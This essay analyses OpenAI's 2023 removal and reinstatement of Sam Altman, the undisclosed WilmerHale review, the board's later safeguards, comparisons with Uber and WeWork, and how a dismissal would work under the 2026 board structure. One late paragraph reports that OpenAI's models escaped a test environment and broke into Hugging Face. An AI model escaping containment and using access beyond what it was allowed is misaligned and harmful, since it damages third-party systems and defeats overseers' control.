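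Companies have ordinary reasons to keep such findings private. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that boards favour investigations by law firms because attorney-client privilege protects the findings, and that publishing them is generally not in a company's interest. Musk had also sued OpenAI shortly before the review ended, and his lawyers would have wanted any written report.

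Farrow contrasted the review with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. Those cases involved accounting fraud at public companies, so OpenAI was not obviously bound to publish as much. But a charity that says its primary duty is "to humanity" has a weaker claim to secrecy than most private companies. Park had warned that secrecy would make OpenAI seem to "have something to hide".

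The lack of a written report may have hurt OpenAI's own board most. When Farrow asked Altman whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had received the oral briefing, Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow this was a lie. Farrow thought it appeared to be untrue, but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. That is quite possible, because Altman was not a director during the review and may not have known whom the lawyers briefed.

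If Farrow's source is right, the later directors have been supervising Altman without knowing what investigators learned about how he treated their predecessors. The number who do know has also fallen. Summers resigned in November 2025 after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Bloomberg Government's *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties* (2025). ABC7 News reported that Taylor was still chairman when he testified in May 2026. The board's knowledge of the most thorough inquiry into its chief executive may therefore depend largely on Taylor's memory.

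Farrow also said that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, shareholders could use Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law to ask for the documents behind the review. That section lets shareholders demand a company's internal records in some circumstances.

OpenAI could not make much use of the review at the *Musk v. Altman* trial either. Musk asked the judge to exclude it, partly because he said OpenAI had been selective about which privileged material it disclosed. If a company discloses its lawyers' favourable conclusions but withholds the evidence behind them, its opponent has no good way to test those conclusions. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) that witnesses could testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but that the defence's witnesses could not tell the jury that a prominent firm had conducted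 an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She was concerned that this would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself", and she did not rule on whether the review was sound.

A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about the firing, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). The public has learned far more about the firing from Musk's lawsuit, which concerned other matters, than from WilmerHale's investigation of it.

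### The new board and its safeguards

After hearing WilmerHale's findings, the committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. Taylor announced that "we have unanimously concluded" that the two were the right leaders for OpenAI. If "we" meant the whole board, D'Angelo had agreed, less than four months after voting to fire Altman. D'Angelo may have changed his mind about Altman's candour or thought that OpenAI could not survive a second dismissal.

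Altman rejoined the board that day. Gerut reported that Brockman did too, but OpenAI announced a seat only for Altman. The board also elected three new directors:

- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who was also a director of the drug company Pfizer.
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, who had earlier been a lawyer for Bill and Hillary Clinton.
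- Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, who had previously run the Facebook app.

The board now had seven members. If a simple majority could still dismiss the chief executive, as David Schizer found it could until October 2025, removing Altman required four votes from the six other directors. The motion would pass even if two of them refused, whereas in November 2023 a single refusal would have blocked it. Altman was therefore formally easier to remove, but the directors had just declared full confidence in him and were unlikely to try.

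Altman told reporters he was "pleased this whole thing is over" and complained that "people with an agenda" had been leaking information to harm OpenAI. He also apologised for how he had handled a dispute with a former director, almost certainly Toner, saying he could have done so "with more grace and care". He did not concede that he had misrepresented McCauley's views to get Toner off the board.

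At the same time, OpenAI announced that it had adopted new corporate governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created more board committees, including one on mission and strategy. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower line for employees and contractors.

A stronger conflict-of-interest policy might have brought Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund to the directors' attention sooner, but OpenAI did not say how it had changed the policy. The whistleblower line does more to address the board's lack of information. In 2023, two executives had been uncomfortable about taking their concerns to the directors, and an anonymous line might have encouraged them to speak earlier. OpenAI's announcement did not specify who reads the reports, and the line would not help the directors much if the reports go to managers who work for Altman.

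Even a well-run whistleblower hotline works only when somebody decides to complain. It would probably not have alerted the directors to the release of ChatGPT, because the people who knew about the launch seem not to have thought the board needed to hear about it. A rule requiring every safety-review decision to go to the board would not have depended on complaints, but OpenAI did not announce one. The new hotline also did not end concern about how the company treats employees who speak up. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers after OpenAI fired safety researchers.

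## Could a better-prepared board have made the removal hold?

WilmerHale criticised the former directors for acting in haste and without warning. More preparation might have helped the removal succeed, but some kinds could have alerted Altman and lost the directors one of their four votes, all of which they needed. For each thing they failed to do, it therefore helps to ask what risks doing it properly would have carried.

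### What the directors left undone

| Missing preparation | Risk of alerting Altman before the vote | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| An inquiry | High, if it involved interviewing staff | Weeks or months of delay |
| A committed successor | Moderate | The candidate might refuse |
| A warning to Microsoft | High before the vote, low just after it | An investor might expect a say |
| A usable public explanation | None | Legal risk, and exposure of confidential sources |
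| A plan for the staff | Low for most of it | Delay, if the plan included the share sale |

The directors had to worry about alerting Altman for less time than their behaviour suggests. Once all four had signed the written decisions that the bylaws seem to have allowed, he could no longer block his dismissal by winning over one of them, though he could still make it more damaging. Delaware law requires prompt notice to board members who have not signed, so the directors could not have waited weeks to tell him. But they could have signed on Thursday evening and spent the next few hours talking to the people whose cooperation they needed.

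An inquiry would have been the hardest step to keep secret, because Altman would have noticed anything like WilmerHale's thirteen-week review within days. The directors could instead have voted without warning to put him on leave and then hired investigators. That would have preserved the surprise and still given him a hearing. Employees would also have had less reason to resign over a decision that the board might reverse in a month or two.

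A suspension would have given Altman time to rally staff and investors, and the investigators might have found too little to justify dismissing him. The directors had checked so little that they should probably have accepted those risks.

If the directors had warned Microsoft a week ahead, Altman would probably have found out, since Nadella was texting him within a day of the firing. But calling Nadella after they had signed, with two or three examples of what Altman had done, would have had little downside. A board responsible for a nonprofit's mission has good reason not to ask an investor's permission, but it can still tell the investor what it has decided. Nadella might still have sided with Altman, but he would have had less reason to think the directors were amateurs.

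The board's failure to give a usable explanation is the hardest omission to excuse, because explaining the decision after the vote could not have alerted Altman. Specific accusations might have led to a lawsuit, but the directors could have protected their sources by citing incidents they knew about firsthand, such as the Startup Fund or the three GPT-4 enhancements.

The directors also had very little time in which an explanation could have helped. By Monday, Sutskever, who had written the 52-page memo of accusations against Altman, had publicly apologised for his part in the removal, and Murati, the memo's main source, was working for Altman's return. The memo would have been less persuasive if the directors had released it then.

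The directors had no real plan for the staff, apparently because they did not think they needed one. Sutskever expected no strong reaction from employees, and the outside directors were poorly placed to correct him. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time and did not think she attended every board meeting in person.

The board could have waited for the tender offer to close, which might have happened as soon as December. Employees would then have had their cash and one less reason to want Altman back. But Altman was already trying to get Toner off the board, and a month was a long time for four directors to stay in agreement. Waiting would also have been an ethical and legal problem, because Thrive and the other buyers would have paid full price while the directors secretly planned to dismiss Altman. The buyers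 might well have sued when they found out.

### Murati, Shear and the Anthropic talks

The directors' plan depended heavily on Murati. She was confident that she could explain the firing, but there is no sign that the directors asked her to commit to defending it if most of the company objected.

The directors could have asked Murati, at little risk, whether she would stand by a dismissal. She had supplied most of the memo's screenshots, and Sutskever testified that it was "possible and likely" that he had shown her the finished document. She therefore probably already knew that the directors were considering Altman's conduct. If she had said no, they would have learned before the vote that they had no successor.

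Murati still thinks her push for Altman's return saved OpenAI. At the Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said she had known at every point what she needed to do. 凤凰网科技 reported that she described this as providing continuity and stability, restoring order and keeping the team working. Toner's remark that Murati did not realise she was the wind is much less flattering.

In both accounts, Murati's choice was decisive, although the two women disagree about what she should have chosen. If they are right, the outcome depended partly on one person, whose support the directors could have tested beforehand. Employees were trying to guess what their colleagues would do, so an interim chief executive who publicly backed the board on Friday night might have persuaded many of them to wait.

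Toner's criticism is somewhat unfair to Murati. Murati later testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, and the directors put her in charge of the company without giving her an explanation she could repeat to its staff. She could not easily provide one herself without revealing that much of the evidence had come from her. It's also not clear that she could have kept the staff from leaving for long once Microsoft had offered them all jobs.

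Emmett Shear, who replaced her on Sunday night, was in a weaker position because he had never worked at OpenAI and had no allies there. In his first public statement, he wrote that he had asked about the reasons for Altman's removal before accepting the job, and that the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. He added that the directors had handled the process and communications very badly, and promised to hire an independent investigator and produce a report within 30 days.

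Soon afterwards, the press reported, citing unnamed sources, that Shear would resign unless the directors gave him written evidence for their decision. The reports were consistent with his promise of an investigation. If they were right, the directors had appointed a chief executive who would not defend the firing until he had seen the case for it. This was a reasonable condition, and a prepared board would have had the written evidence ready for him.

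The talks with Anthropic were even less developed, and accounts differ on who started them. According to press reports that week, OpenAI's directors approached Dario Amodei. Sutskever testified that he did not know who made the first approach, but then said that "they reached out with a proposal", apparently meaning Anthropic. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether any director had heard from Anthropic that month, Sutskever said he had heard only speculation.

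Sutskever learned of the proposal from Toner on a board call. He then joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, but he could not say which practical obstacles had ended the talks.

If the directors called first, that would suggest they had begun looking for a long-term solution only after the vote. On either account of who called first, they had not arranged a merger in advance. Preparing one would have meant telling a competitor, and probably its lawyers and investors, that OpenAI was about to dismiss its chief executive.

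A merger would also have made it harder to win over the staff, given Toner's recent paper and her past association with Open Philanthropy. Sutskever confirmed to OpenAI's lawyer that Holden Karnofsky, who he believed had also been associated with Open Philanthropy, was married to Daniela Amodei. None of this shows that Toner acted improperly, but many employees would have seen a merger as a takeover by a rival with connections to the board.

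### Two founders who stayed out

Travis Kalanick's removal from Uber in 2017 seems better prepared than Sam Altman's from OpenAI, but Uber's investors forced him out, not its board. That February, a former engineer published an account of sexual harassment at the company. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to investigate its culture, and in June the board adopted all his recommendations. Kalanick went on leave. A week later, five large investors led by the venture capital firm Benchmark demanded his resignation in a letter, and he resigned within hours.

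The investors held only about 40 per cent of the votes. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for Kalanick's return, but they were less than a tenth of the staff. He kept his board seat and appointed two more directors that September, but he never got his job back.

Uber had no successor ready and went about two months without a chief executive before it hired Dara Khosrowshahi, so the lack of a committed successor can't by itself explain why Altman's removal failed. Uber's inquiry was also very different from the one OpenAI's directors would have needed. The harassment claims were already public, so Kalanick could not easily have stopped an investigation, whereas most of the complaints about Altman were known only to a few insiders.

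Adam Neumann's departure from the office-rental company WeWork is a more extreme case. He held enough high-vote shares to dismiss the entire board. But in September 2019, after investors balked at WeWork's planned share listing, several directors and SoftBank, the company's largest investor, pressed him to step down as chief executive. WeWork was running out of money, and SoftBank was the most likely source of more. Neumann stepped down, and SoftBank later agreed to give him a package worth up to $1.7 billion.

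| | Uber, 2017 | WeWork, 2019 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the votes | Split between Kalanick and investors | Neumann | The directors who removed Altman |
| What the main investors wanted | Kalanick's resignation | Neumann's resignation | Altman's return |
| Whether staff could leave together | No offer for the whole staff | No offer for the whole staff | Yes, to Microsoft |
| Result | Kalanick stayed out | Neumann stayed out | Altman returned in five days |

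In all three companies, the side with the main investors' support won, regardless of who had the votes. Neumann could legally have stayed, and OpenAI's directors could legally have kept Altman out. The outcomes also fit a difference in what the companies depended on. Uber's drivers and customers would not have followed Kalanick to a new company, and WeWork's leases would have stayed with WeWork.

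Three cases are too few to isolate the effect of money, though. Kalanick's and Neumann's failings had become public and were costing investors money before either man left. OpenAI's investors had seen no comparable harm, and the directors gave them little evidence that Altman had done anything wrong.

Poor preparation made the removal very unlikely to succeed. OpenAI's directors could have secured Murati's support or learned that they lacked it, suspended Altman pending an inquiry, and given staff and Nadella specific reasons on the first day. The removal might then have held, but the odds were probably still worse than even, because the directors could not have changed who funded the company, and Microsoft and Thrive had strong financial reasons to want Altman back.

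### How the same attempt would run today

A board that wanted to dismiss Altman in December 2026 would have different powers and more members than the 2023 board. OpenAI listed eight directors of its foundation after the 2025 restructuring. The foundation added two chief executives from banking in July 2026, and in September it announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the old board had once considered. If nobody has left since, the foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom also vote on the board of the operating company, OpenAI Group.

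| Foundation director | Background | Vote on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Co-founder of Sierra | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Chairman of Global Infrastructure Partners | Yes |
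| Nicole Seligman | Former Sony executive | Yes |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | Yes |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | No, observer only |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | No, observer only |

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The foundation keeps these powers as long as it holds special Class N shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. Delaware News (2025) published the Delaware attorney general's matching conditions.

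The foundation is not alone in being able to remove the company's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that two-thirds of shareholders can also do so, though shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, the foundation held 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 and everyone else 47. If each share carried one vote, shareholders acting against the foundation's wishes would have needed Microsoft's support and about 84 per cent of the remaining shares. That would be hard to arrange, but easier if new share issues reduced the foundation's stake.

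The directors could plausibly dismiss Altman in two ways. One, according to David Schizer's analysis, is a vote by two-thirds of the non-employee directors on the company's board. With eight such directors, six would have to vote for dismissal, so three refusals would block it.

The foundation could also replace company directors who refused. If a simple majority is enough, this would take six of the foundation's eleven votes. With Kolter and Christiano in favour, Altman's opponents would need only four of the eight other outside directors. But those four would have to vote to remove as many as four colleagues from the company's board, a much more drastic step than voting to replace a chief executive.

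The overlap between the boards makes either route less likely. The foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. Not For Private Gain argued that if directors are loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's power to appoint and remove them is "effectively meaningless". The California agreement requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, which may help them recognise a conflict but won't remove it.

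Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That overlooks the board's removal of the chief executive in November 2023, although its failure to make the removal hold is also the best evidence for his conclusion.

Christiano's appointment improved matters a little. The attorneys general had given the foundation a year from the restructuring to have a second director who served only on its board, and Christiano joined about a month before that deadline. Under the California text, a "current" director was to make the change. Taken literally, this meant an existing member should have given up a seat on the company's board. But Christiano serves much the same purpose, and he brings the safety expertise that the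 replacement board of 2023 lacked. He also sits on the Safety and Security Committee.

According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had met no resistance. The directors therefore have a working alternative to dismissing Altman when the dispute is about a release, though it would be less useful in a dispute about whether he tells them the truth.

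The directors may still depend heavily on him for information. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and in early September the foundation still had no chief executive of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Employees had noticed warning signs as early as May, but OpenAI has not said whether they told the committee. If the employees did not, the directors were again missing important safety information.

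Finding a successor might be even harder than in 2023. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites reporting by The Verge that Brockman now runs OpenAI day to day, while several other senior executives have left. The company might therefore depend less on Altman's daily work, but the obvious interim chief executive would be Brockman, who resigned within hours of Altman's firing in 2023.

The foundation also has much more money at stake. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), its shares alone were worth about $140 billion at the end of 2025. If dismissing Altman cut their value by a tenth, the foundation would lose $14 billion, or more than 300 times what it gave in grants that year. The directors could properly consider such a loss, since the money is for charitable work, but the risk gives even a director with no personal stake a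 reason to keep a valuable chief executive.

When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. It is unclear whether dismissing a chief executive would count as such a question. It might if he had made a false statement about a safety review, but probably not if the statement was about his outside investments.

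OpenAI is also preparing to list its shares on the stock market. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus by June. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) saw the appointments of Vélez and Vince as part of the preparation. Not For Private Gain objected that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, which could make it harder for them to challenge OpenAI's management. In November, Brockman said OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

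By 1 December, OpenAI was planning to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after lowering both targets because investors were less interested than it had expected.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's rights will survive the listing. A listing would not automatically end the Class N powers, and the foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken them. But public shareholders could see within minutes how much a dismissal had cost them, and some would probably sue.

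The listing could eventually weaken the staff's reason to rally behind Altman. In 2023, many employees were waiting for a single share sale that seemed to depend on his return. Once employees can sell on the stock market, they will no longer depend on one investor completing a deal. Until then, a board that dismissed Altman would again do so while the company was trying to raise money and its employees were waiting to sell.
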